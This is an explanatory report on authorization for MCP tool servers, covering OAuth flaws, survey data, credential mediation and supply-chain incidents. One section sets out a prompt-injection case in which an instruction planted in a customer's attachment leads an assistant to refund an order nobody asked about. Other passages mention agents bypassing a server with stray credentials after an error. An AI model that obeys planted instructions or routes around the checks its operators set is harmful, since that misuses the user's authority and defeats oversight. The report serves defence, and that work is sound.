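A thief who takes the signing key can do whatever the client can. An AWS secret in a plain-text configuration file is as easy to steal as any other key, and a thief can use it to produce valid SigV4 signatures. DPoP has the same limitation if the client saves its private key next to the token. DPoP works best when the operating system or a security chip holds the key and signs on request without releasing it. Fett and colleagues note that applications on a user's device often have such storage, which makes DPoP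 a good fit for an assistant like Ana's.

### How MCP's rules developed

MCP launched in November 2024 without formal authorization requirements, according to mcpservers-dev's developers' guide, *What Changed in MCP Spec 2025-03-26?* The March 2025 revision introduced rules based on OAuth.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) gave tokens an audience by requiring clients to send the `resource` parameter. It also requires a token on every HTTP request, even when several requests belong to the same session. The November 2025 revision added Client ID Metadata Documents and let clients request further permissions as they need them, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

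Besides removing sessions, the revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Dynamic registration still works with authorization servers that don't support the newer method. The revision also introduced the `iss` check and forbids clients from using one authorization server's credentials at another. The identity company Descope (2025), which has updated its guide to MCP authorization for the new rules, considers this the most significant revision since the guide first appeared. For the security of a single token, the June 2025 revision arguably mattered more, because a token that any server might accept is a much bigger problem than an outdated registration method.

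No revision has made authorization compulsory. The Model Context Protocol (2025) text of November calls it optional, and so does the current one.

### What changed when sessions ended

Before July 2026, a client opened a session with a handshake. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. The rules already required a token on each request, but a careless developer could check it only during the handshake and accept the session ID alone on later requests. The session ID would then have worked as a bearer credential without a scope or an audience.

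The new revision has no protocol session to misuse in this way. But a server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time on each request can still accept a token that the authorization server has revoked. To detect the revocation, it has to query the authorization server.

Some tasks still take several calls, and the server needs a way to connect them. In MCP, the server creates an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. For example, the shop might create a draft refund, `draft_77`, and have the assistant submit it in a second call. The release candidate announcement presents the model's ability to see and reason about such identifiers as an advantage, but this visibility also means that they can end up in conversation logs or in front of other tools. The server therefore has to check that `draft_77` belongs to the person named in the token. Otherwise,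 any employee with a valid token who learned the identifier could submit Ana's draft.

When a server needs the user to confirm something, it ends its response and includes a `requestState` value, which the client sends back with the user's answer. In the announcement's example, the server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" with a `requestState` that looks random but is just an encoded list of three files named a, b and c. If a server relied on such a value without protecting it, a modified client could show the user that question and then return a different list. The server could prevent this by signing the value before sending it and verifying the signature when it comes back. The access token wouldn't help, because it would be valid for either list.

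### Proof of possession is still a proposal

MCP does not yet have an official specification for DPoP. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of March 2026 listed a DPoP proposal, SEP-1932, as under review, but only among topics on which the project's lead maintainers weren't actively organising work. In August, finalising DPoP and encouraging its adoption became a priority. As of the roadmap's 16 November 2026 update, the specification still wasn't final, and the Agent Identity working group responsible for it was still forming. The maintainers had moved the next MCP release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and they describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a firm commitment. DPoP could therefore miss that release too.

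An earlier directory of MCP's working groups gives the status "Completed" to a group whose work included DPoP, but that status applies to the group, not to the specification.

In principle, an organization that controls both the client and the server could use DPoP today, but it would have to break MCP's rule that clients put the word `Bearer` before the token, because DPoP uses its own label. A server that supports both schemes must reject a DPoP token sent as an ordinary bearer token, so an unmodified MCP client would fail to connect. This incompatibility is a good reason to want a common specification.

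DPoP also depends on HTTP headers, which MCP's local transport doesn't have. An individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, proposes a different format called EPOP that would work for MCP and other protocols without HTTP. The draft is a work in progress and expires in January 2027 unless renewed. MCP's maintainers are also considering sending HTTP messages over the local transport, so that DPoP could be used there without a new format.

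Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) also argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that existing standards are enough. Their draft, whose authors work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, applies OAuth and related standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. This seems right for proof of possession, because Ana's assistant needs to keep a private key and sign with it just as other software does, even though a language model chose the tool call.

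### A valid token and a planted instruction

Suppose the customer's complaint about order 1142 includes an attached document with a prompt injection, an instruction to refund order 1143 as well. Ana asks the assistant to read the complaint and refund order 1142. The model also follows the injected instruction, and the client sends two refund calls.

The server checks the second call the same way as the first. The token has a valid signature, comes from the right authorization server, and hasn't expired. Its audience is the shop's MCP server and its scope includes refunds. With DPoP, the proof would be valid because Ana's client made it with its own key. With mutual TLS, the client would present its real certificate. Even a signature over the whole message would pass, since the client signs after the model has filled in "1143". All these checks would pass because nobody has stolen a credential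 or altered a message, so the server would pay out the second refund.

Fett and colleagues discuss a similar limit. An attacker who can run code inside the client can produce valid proofs even when the key can't leave its hardware, and DPoP doesn't try to prevent this. The planted sentence is an even easier attack because it requires no code on Ana's computer. The assistant makes the call, and the client signs it as usual.

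Signing the message would let the shop show, after the refund, that the assistant's client had sent "1143" and that no proxy had changed the number. This would help an investigation, but the shop would already have paid out the money.

A narrower scope could stop the refund. Like a refund-only key, the scope `refunds:write` covers every order in the shop. If the token allowed only a refund of order 1142, the server would refuse order 1143, however convincing the document was. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express this. Instead of a short scope name, the client asks for a structured permission, such as this one:

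```json
{ "type": "refund", "order_id": "1142", "max_amount": 4900 }
```

MCP has not adopted this. The charter of its Authorization Interest Group lists Rich Authorization Requests, and separate scopes for individual tools or resources, as topics for discussion. MCP does let a server use a call's arguments to decide which scopes it needs, so the shop could, for example, require a separate scope for refunds above a certain amount. But MCP has no standard way to limit authorization to one order, so the shop would have to build that itself. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), from the network security vendor Tigera, goes a little too far in arguing that authorization of individual requests remains outside the specification and is therefore up to whoever runs the server.

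It is safer to limit the token's permissions based on Ana's original request, before the model has read anything from the customer. If the assistant requests its token after reading the document, the model may ask for permission to refund both orders. The same can happen if the server refuses the second call and the client asks Ana to approve a wider token, as MCP recommends when a client acts for a user. In both cases, the limit helps only if Ana notices what she is approving.

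Confirmation instead means asking Ana about the call the assistant is about to make. The host can ask before sending the call, or the server can ask using the mechanism behind "Delete 3 files?". Ana would see a refund for order 1143, which she never mentioned, and refuse. But when the server asks, the answer comes back through the client. The server can authenticate the client but can't tell whether Ana pressed a button or the client answered for her.

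*Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP*, a proposal presented at the MCP Dev Summit (2026), avoids this by sending the request to the user's phone. The slides show a notification in which an agent asks to read one spreadsheet for 15 minutes, with buttons to deny or approve. The authorization server gets the answer directly from the user, so the agent can't approve the request on the user's behalf, and the agent gets a token for that file only. The proposed extension is optional and would cover only clients that have their own credentials.

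For the refund, the notification should give the order number, the amount and the customer's name, and the server should take these from the call and its own records. If the model wrote the text, the document containing the planted instruction could also influence the wording. If the notification said only that the support assistant was requesting permission to issue refunds, Ana would probably approve it, since she had just asked for a refund.

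## How deployed tool servers authenticate their callers

MCP makes authorization optional, so the operator of each remote server decides whether and how callers must authenticate. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the largest survey of these choices. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and confirmed that 7,973 were live remote MCP servers. They also checked a sample of 100 by hand.

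Of the live servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. The rest were split almost evenly between OAuth (30.45%) and static tokens or keys (29.00%).

The 40.55% includes some serious exposures, such as a server that left a customer database open. But most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, and some servers, such as one that searches public documentation, have no reason to identify callers. An abandoned experiment also counts as much toward the percentage as a server with thousands of users.

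Companies as well as hobbyists leave servers open. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes unauthenticated servers at organisations that include Fortune 500 companies. The exposures it lists include employees' personal data and write and delete access to production systems. Zhou and colleagues' method would also miss many company servers, because FOFA and Shodan can't reach private networks and may not index servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks. Their figures cover only publicly indexed MCP servers, not local ones.

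### Other counts of open servers

Other studies give very different percentages, mostly because they sampled different servers. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them for vulnerabilities. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

Padilla's figure of 91.8% without OAuth covers only MCP servers that completed the protocol's opening handshake, and excludes those that answered with an authentication error. A well-configured server that uses OAuth should demand a token on the first request, so it would have been excluded. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten MCP servers lack OAuth. Padilla's discussion also calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", although a server without OAuth may require an API key instead. In the one scan for which Padilla reports the number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call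 their tools without a credential.

Padilla also found 687 tools across the 640 servers whose names or descriptions indicated that they ran shell commands, and none required authentication. Anyone who can call such a tool may be able to take over the machine running it. Counts of these servers go out of date quickly, since 193 of the 464 had stopped responding as MCP servers three days later.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found the opposite pattern. Of 76 reachable servers, 63 required authentication, 7 were open and 6 failed to connect properly. The proportion requiring authentication is high mostly because of where the servers came from. Sohail tried 150 servers listed by Smithery and only 29 from MCP's official registry. Smithery also hosts MCP servers and puts its own OAuth sign-in in front of them, and none of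 the 56 Smithery-listed servers that Sohail reached was open. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, 10 required authentication and 7 were open.

Sohail concludes that authentication depends strongly on the hosting platform, but grants that careful developers might prefer Smithery. The platform is the more likely explanation, because Smithery gives developers a sign-in they don't have to build. If so, changing a few platforms' defaults could protect more servers than asking thousands of developers to read the specification. The sample is small, though, and Sohail's June 2025 date for the measurement is doubtful, because *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP registry, found no version record there from before September 2025.

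Requiring a sign-in also stops outsiders from listing a server's tools to check their descriptions for planted instructions. Sohail's scanner could therefore examine only the seven open servers, and it found nothing malicious in them. Callers still have to decide whether to trust a server that demands a token.

A trend is hard to infer from these counts. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers without authorization controls. Zhou and colleagues' percentage implies about 3,230 open servers five months later. The number may well have tripled, but Zhou and colleagues may also just have searched more widely. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, and Padilla cites about 21,000 from a Censys search three days later. MCP doesn't grow that fast, so most of the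 difference must come from how the searches identified a server.

### What Zhou and colleagues found behind the sign-in page

A server that uses OAuth can still implement the sign-in incorrectly. To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues had to connect a real client, sign in with their own accounts and watch the messages. They report that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised an endpoint for dynamic registration, which lets an unknown client register itself, but they found only 119 that supported it and that they could test.

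The researchers used Visual Studio Code's Copilot as the client and recorded its traffic with Burp Suite, a tool for inspecting web requests. Their software first separated messages for the sign-in between the client and the MCP server from those for a sign-in at an upstream service. It could find some flaws from these messages alone. To find others, it sent altered requests, such as one with an unregistered client ID, and checked whether the server refused them. The researchers inspected consent pages themselves. The software raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand and rejected 54.

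They looked for nine kinds of flaw in four groups:

| Group | Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Client registration | The authorization server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Access to upstream services | The sign-in to the MCP server uses PKCE, but the one to the upstream service doesn't | 12 |
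| Access to upstream services | An attacker can alter a return address that the MCP server keeps in an unprotected value | 7 |
| Clients on users' own computers | The server accepts a sign-in without PKCE or with its weak form | 81 |
| Clients on users' own computers | The consent page doesn't show where the browser will go next | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
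| Common OAuth mistakes | An authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The value that ties a response to its sign-in request is missing or predictable | 3 |

Every server had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the groups. The counts in the last column add up to 335, ten more than the 325 confirmed flaws, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall result.

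### How a stranger could sign in as Ana

The most common flaw is that the authorization server lets anyone register a client under any name and with any return address. If the shop's server has this flaw, an attacker can register a client called "support-assistant", give their own website as the return address and send Ana a link that starts a sign-in. The link opens the shop's real sign-in page, so Ana has no reason to distrust the web address or the request for her password. After she signs in and approves, the authorization server sends her browser to the attacker's website with the authorization code. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the refund tool as Ana.

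PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the sign-in and so has the verifier. The token would also pass the shop's checks on each request, because it comes from the right authorization server, has the right audience and carries permissions that Ana approved. The shop would record her as the person who made the refunds.

Ana's best chance to notice the fraud is on the consent page, if the page shows the address her browser will go to next. But 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the address, so their users would have to recognise the fraud from details such as the client's name, which the attacker chose.

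Zhou and colleagues did not take over anyone's account and tried complete attacks only in controlled environments. They reported the flaws to the vendors, and nine received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven of these concern this kind of registration. The researchers recommend that authorization servers restrict return addresses, always show them to the user and replace dynamic registration with Client ID Metadata Documents.

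### How far the result extends

The 119 tested servers are less than 5% of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, and they are not a random sample. All of them supported dynamic registration, the feature in which the most common flaw occurs. Servers that accept only clients approved in advance can't have that flaw, and the sample excluded them. The study therefore doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed, even though every server it tested was.

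The 114 cases are arguably a risk built into open registration rather than 114 programming errors. Dynamic registration lets a client connect to a server that has no record of it. An assistant that runs on a website needs a redirect URI on that website, so a server that accepts only redirect URIs already on its list will reject some legitimate new clients. MCP's maintainers deprecated dynamic registration two months after the study appeared.

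Even if this objection is accepted and the registration flaws are set aside, 102 of the 119 servers had at least one of the two flaws involving clients on users' own computers. Accepting a sign-in without PKCE is hard to defend as a design choice. MCP clients must use PKCE, so a server that requires it rejects no client that follows the rules.

Developers of MCP servers may not be unusually careless. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to bypass PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it and 68% of the MCP servers. The two studies tested different things in different ways, so the gap may not mean much.

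### Which credentials servers use upstream

An earlier survey seems to show much less use of OAuth. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers open-source MCP servers and was produced for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for AI agents and other software. Skverer reports that 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

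Skverer downloaded the README files (the introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the repositories from these files, without reading the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages probably refer to some 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the title. The model also put 26.4% in an "unknown" category, so the true shares of static keys and OAuth could both be considerably higher. Skverer warns that the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials at all, and reports no comparison with human labels.

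Skverer's study and Zhou and colleagues' mostly looked at different hops, so the differences between their figures may not reflect rapid progress, even though OAuth was at 8.5% in October 2025 and 30% in May 2026, and static credentials were at 53% and 29%. Skverer began by asking where MCP servers keep the credentials for the API requests they make, such as GitHub tokens and database passwords, and discusses OAuth in terms of whether the "downstream platform" supports it. Those credentials are for the second hop, from MCP server to upstream service, although some README files may also describe what callers need. Zhou and colleagues counted what remote servers require on the first hop, from caller to server.

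The two surveys could both correctly classify the shop's server, yet put it in different categories. If Ana signs in through OAuth and the server then uses one shared key with the payment company, Zhou and colleagues would count it under OAuth and Skverer would count it under static keys. The surveys also cover different populations, since a GitHub repository may contain a local server that no remote caller can reach, and many deployed servers have no public code.

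Leaked credentials are further evidence that static keys are common on the second hop. The 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files that *Agent Authenticator* mentions come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers public GitHub in 2025. Most of the common types were keys for services such as Google, Perplexity, Figma and Notion, or database connection strings. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, confirmed that 2,117 of them worked, but more may have worked because it has no automatic test for many kinds.

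GitGuardian partly blames the official setup guides for popular servers, which show the API key as a command-line argument or as a value in the configuration file. Developers then publish that file with their code. Some developers put keys in the server's own code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found a spreadsheet server whose published code contained a working key for Google's Gemini model, which anyone could have used at the owner's expense. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), which analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers, also found leaked bearer tokens and API keys.

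### What adopting OAuth would fix

These figures support using OAuth over no authentication, despite its flaws. An attacker needs only an open server's address to misuse it, while the registration attack also requires a user with an account to follow a link and approve the request. OAuth is harder to compare with static keys because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the servers that used keys in the same depth, and those servers may have just as many problems. Padilla writes that the static tokens described in the study's vulnerability reports were often predictable or empty.

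The claim that adopting OAuth solves the problem is much weaker, because the 119 servers had all adopted it and most of them left out checks that protect the sign-in. A stronger token wouldn't have made up for the missing checks, because if the attacker starts the sign-in, even a token tied to its holder's private key would be tied to the attacker's key.

OAuth on the first hop also doesn't change how the server authenticates on the second hop. Smithery's servers did best in Sohail's count, but GitGuardian's researchers had found a flaw in how Smithery built the servers it hosted. The flaw exposed a token that gave control over more than 3,000 of those servers and access to thousands of customers' API keys. An attacker with those keys could have called the upstream services directly, without going through Smithery's sign-in page.

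Zhou and colleagues found 81 servers that use OAuth on both hops, but they looked only at servers already selected for using it with callers. None of these surveys measured both hops across a broad sample, so it is unknown how many servers require an OAuth token from Ana and then call the payment company with a key that the whole shop shares.

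## Who should hold the credential: the agent or a server in between

Ana's assistant could refund order 1142 without the shop's MCP server if it had a command shell and a copy of the payment company's API key. It would send the request directly to the payment company, as the PocketOS agent did with its deletion request to Railway. Under *server mediation*, a server holds the upstream credential, in this case the API key, and checks each call before deciding whether to pass it on.

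An MCP server doesn't guarantee mediation. A local server usually takes its key from a file that Ana's account can read, so an assistant with a shell can read the key too. A remote server might keep the key safe but still carry out every refund anyone requests.

### Where to put central control

A company can control its agents' tool calls centrally at the identity provider, at a gateway or at the tool server. The identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, is the service employees use to sign in to their work applications. A gateway is a server between the assistant and many tool servers, so the assistant connects to one address for refunds, email and documents. The tool server is the MCP server that carries out the call. For a refund, it contacts the payment company.

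| Place | What it can refuse | What it can record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Ana's access to the refund server through this assistant | That it approved her access, for which client and when |
| Gateway | Any call to the refund tool, or one whose arguments break a rule, such as a refund above a set amount | The caller, the tool, the arguments and the response |
| Tool server | A refund for an order that Ana isn't handling, or for more than the customer paid | The call, the request to the payment company and the company's answer |

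The identity provider takes no part in the refund itself, so its records don't show whether or how often Ana's assistant uses the token.

A gateway receives every call sent through it, so it can apply rules that involve several tools. For example, it could stop an assistant from emailing outsiders after the assistant has opened customer records. But it normally has no access to the shop's orders, so it can't check whether order 1142 qualifies for a refund. The tool server can check that, but it doesn't receive the assistant's calls to other tools.

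The shop can add checks to its own refund server, but not to a server that another company runs. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that MCP belongs to, notes that visibility and control are harder to maintain when clients connect to outside servers. The shop then has to rely on its identity provider, a gateway and whatever settings the other company offers.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

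In ordinary OAuth, Ana approves each connection between her assistant and a server herself. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) points out that this connection isn't visible to her company's identity provider, even if she signs in to both applications through that provider. The shop's security team may therefore not know about it.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, gives the decision to the identity provider. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the flow, which for Ana would go like this:

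1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The MCP client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the refund server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for instance whether Ana belongs to the support team. If the policy allows the access, it issues an identity assertion, known as an ID-JAG.
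4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the refund server's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
5. The client sends the access token with the refund call, as in ordinary OAuth.

The content of Ana's ID-JAG might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://login.shop.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.shop.example",
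  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "jti": "b81f6c02e9",
  "iat": 1791367140,
  "exp": 1791367440
}
```

The audience (`aud`) is the authorization server, so the client can't use the ID-JAG to call the refund tool directly. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the ID-JAG as a statement that this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server, and the ID-JAG doesn't mention order 1142.

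This route gives a new employee the right servers on first sign-in and prevents anyone from accidentally connecting a personal account to a work tool. If the refund server accepts only this route, the attack in which a stranger registers a client and sends Ana a link should also fail, because there is no longer an approval page to send her to.

The Model Context Protocol announcement also promises "one auditable trail across every connector", but that trail covers only access decisions. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) explains that the extension doesn't inspect traffic after the client has its token, and that companies still need their own controls on individual actions.

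An access token that Ana's client already has can keep working after revocation until it expires, because the identity provider isn't involved in individual tool calls in this flow. The documentation's claim that revocation takes effect immediately across all clients is therefore true only for new ID-JAGs, which the identity provider can immediately refuse to issue.

In principle an ID-JAG could be much narrower. Parecki and colleagues allow it to carry the structured permissions of Rich Authorization Requests, which could specify one order and a maximum amount. The identity provider would then need the details of order 1142 before issuing the ID-JAG, which is hard to combine with approving a whole team's access in advance.

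Adoption was limited at launch. Okta, where Parecki works, was the only supported identity provider, and the announcement named seven servers that supported the extension. A month later, Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Other servers have probably added support since, but a company that adopts the extension will likely still need ordinary OAuth or keys for many of its tools.

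### The confused deputy and token passthrough

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An assistant that refunds order 1143 because of a sentence in a customer's complaint is an example, since the assistant has the authority to issue refunds and the customer doesn't.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a more specific version, which affects MCP servers that use OAuth on both hops. Suppose the payment company lets employees authorize the shop's server individually, so the shop no longer needs a shared key. The server uses the same client ID at the payment company for all of them, and it also lets unknown MCP clients register. An attacker could then do the following:

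1. Ana connects her real assistant. The shop's server sends her browser to the payment company, where she approves the server's access. The payment company stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
2. The attacker registers a client with the shop's server, gives their own website as the return address and sends Ana a link.
3. Ana clicks the link. Her browser goes to the payment company with the shop's client ID and the cookie, and the payment company skips its approval page.
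4. The payment company sends an authorization code to the shop's server. The server exchanges it for a token, then creates its own code for the client that started the sign-in and sends Ana's browser to the attacker's website with that code.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for an MCP access token and can issue refunds as Ana.

The shop's server wrongly treats Ana's approval as covering every client that connects through it. The payment company hasn't made an obvious mistake, because Ana did approve the shop's server. MCP requires such a server to show its own consent page for each new client before sending the browser to the payment company. The page must show the client's name, the permissions and the return address. The server must also store approvals separately for each client, so that Ana's approval of her assistant doesn't count for the attacker's program.

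*Token passthrough* is a different mistake, tempting because it seems to let the payment company know that Ana is involved. Her client obtains a token meant for the payment company and sends it to the shop's MCP server. The server copies the token into its own request without checking the token's audience, and the payment company accepts it and makes the refund.

MCP forbids this partly because it lets callers avoid the server's controls. A client with a token that the payment company accepts can call that company directly and skip any refund limit set by the shop's server. A thief can also send a stolen token through the shop's server and use the server as a proxy to extract data.

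Passthrough also makes incidents harder to investigate. The MCP server may not be able to read a token that another company issued, in which case it can't tell which client is calling. The payment company's log may show Ana's client as the source of a request that the shop's server sent. With two separate tokens, the shop's server can identify its caller, and the payment company can identify the server. If the server's own token was issued for Ana, the payment company can identify her as well.

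### Command-line tools or a remote server

In 2026, developers debated whether agents need MCP servers. Eric Holmes argued that command-line tools already have working authentication. GitHub's command-line tool, for example, lets a developer sign in once and keeps the token in the operating system's credential store. An agent that runs the tool uses the same login, and nobody has to build or operate a server.

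If the agent uses the developer's own GitHub credential, GitHub has the advantage of seeing which developer's account made the request, though it can't tell whether the developer or the agent typed the command. If the agent went through a company server with one shared GitHub token, GitHub would see only the company.

Charles Chen, an engineer at the software company Motion, defends remote servers in *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (chrlschn.dev, March 2026). He grants that command-line tools often use fewer tokens, here meaning the pieces of text that a model processes and providers charge for. MCP clients normally load every tool's description and argument format at the start, whereas a model has already learned to use common programs such as `git` and `curl` from its training data and needs no description of them. An agent can also chain commands to filter a large result before any of it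 reaches the model.

Chen argues that most of this saving disappears when the tools are a company's own. The model has never seen the shop's refund program, so it has to read the help text, often over several turns, which contains much the same information as an MCP description. He gives no measurements, so the difference could still be large for some tools.

His main argument is that a remote MCP server makes keys and tools easier for an organisation to manage. If every developer's agent calls an API directly, every developer needs a key to it. With a remote MCP server, developers sign in through OAuth and the keys stay on the server. When someone leaves, the company revokes their access to the server and doesn't have to replace the API keys, because that person never had them. The company can also update a tool in one place and see which tools people use and where they fail.

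Chen doesn't extend this to local servers. He thinks MCP over stdio is probably unnecessary in most cases and more complicated than a simple command-line program. This seems right for security, because the key is still on the user's computer and the company still has no central record of the calls.

MCP's maintainers took a similar position in the Agentic AI Foundation's panel *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (April 2026). Clare Liguori of AWS called MCP a "control point" where companies can add policy and authentication and restrict what agents do. The panel accepted that command-line tools suit local work that a person supervises. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft added that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges".

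The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a developer watching an agent on a laptop has different needs from a company with hundreds of agents. Chen's argument also supports a central server more than it supports MCP. Without MCP, the shop could still write a command-line refund tool that signs Ana in to the shop's own API, which could hold the payment key, check the order and log the refund.

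MCP's advantage is that every call has the tool's name and arguments in the same place, so a gateway can apply rules to tools from many vendors. To do this for an agent with a shell, a company would have to interpret arbitrary commands or decrypt traffic to many different APIs. Running a gateway adds work, though, and a company with two tools and five employees may reasonably decide it isn't worth it.

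### What mediation protects, and how it fails

Suppose the shop moves its payment key from employees' computers to the refund server. The assistant can't leak the key because it no longer has it, every refund goes through the server's checks, and the server can distinguish Ana's calls from her colleagues'. Each of these benefits depends on other conditions being met.

Keeping the key away from the assistant protects against prompt injections aimed at extracting it and against malware that searches Ana's files. It would also have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. But a planted instruction can still make the assistant misuse the key through the refund tool, so the protection depends on what the tools allow. A tool that refunds one order up to a fixed amount is much safer than one that sends any request to the payment company, because the second would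 let the agent do nearly everything the key allows.

The server can leak the key too. IBM disclosed a flaw in its ContextForge MCP Gateway that let a user with developer privileges run a small filter program on the gateway. The program could read the gateway's environment variables, including database credentials and cryptographic keys, which the user could then use to forge administrator tokens. IBM's bulletin doesn't describe a known attack, but the flaw shows why a gateway should let its users run as little code as possible near its credentials.

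The server can check every refund only if there is no other way to make one. If an old copy of the payment key is still on Ana's laptop, an assistant with a shell can use it and bypass the server. A credential for a different account would also let the assistant do this. An agent may bypass the server without any hostile instruction, because it got an error from the MCP tool and looked for another way to finish the task.

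The shop should therefore create a new key for the server and revoke the old one. If the payment company allows it, the shop can also restrict the new key to requests from the refund server's network address. It could run the assistant on a machine that can't reach the payment company directly, but this may be impractical for a developer who needs general internet access.

The server can tell callers apart if each one presents its own credential. But if the server uses a shared key with the payment company, the company still can't tell which requests come from Ana. It therefore can't set per-employee limits or notice that one employee's account has started issuing hundreds of refunds. The shop's server has to do both, and an investigator who starts from a suspicious payment needs the shop's records to trace it to Ana.

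Having a server hold the key is still a clear improvement for the refund tool, provided that the server offers narrow tools, the key exists nowhere else and every caller has a separate identity. Most of the benefit disappears if the agent keeps a general shell and its old credentials.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to those companies' other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. Salesloft's servers held the OAuth tokens for these connections. The attack is a good example of what can happen when one service holds credentials for many companies, although Drift predates most MCP deployments and there is no sign that an AI agent took part.

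According to Salesloft, CyberScoop reports, intruders had access to the company's GitHub account for several months, up to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. When CyberScoop published its article, Salesloft had not explained how they first got into the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. They searched this data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords, which customers' staff may have put into support cases. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) adds that the stolen tokens included ones for Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

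A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said over 700 organisations were potentially affected. According to SecurityWeek, Salesforce said that only a small number of customer instances had been accessed. The two statements may be consistent, since "potentially affected" is a broad category and 700 is a small part of Salesforce's customer base.

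The attackers took the tokens from the service behind the chatbots on customers' websites, so keeping credentials away from the agent gave no protection. They then sent their queries to Salesforce from outside Drift. Larsen and colleagues list the Tor anonymity network and rented cloud servers among the sources of the traffic. Salesforce accepted the tokens from there, so any checks in Drift's own software would have made no difference.

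Tokens tied to a private key might have stopped this, but only if Salesloft had kept the private keys somewhere the attackers couldn't reach.

Central storage did make it easier to end the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every access and refresh token for the Drift application, without waiting for hundreds of customers to each find and replace a key. But the attackers had already been exporting data for twelve days. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't tell them that attackers had stolen their tokens. The wider advice to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised came on 28 August.

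### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that companies mainly use to send requests to language models from different providers. It also offers gateways for MCP tools and agents. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

In the March attack, two bad versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to the company's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) repeats a company statement that companies using LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

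Even so, the damage seems to have been large. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A link to a domain doesn't prove that attackers stole credentials from the company's gateway, since the affected software could instead have been on a developer's laptop.

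*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to LiteLLM's own gateway, whose master key had been in a public repository since May. The exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens and then to a malicious release on 21 October.

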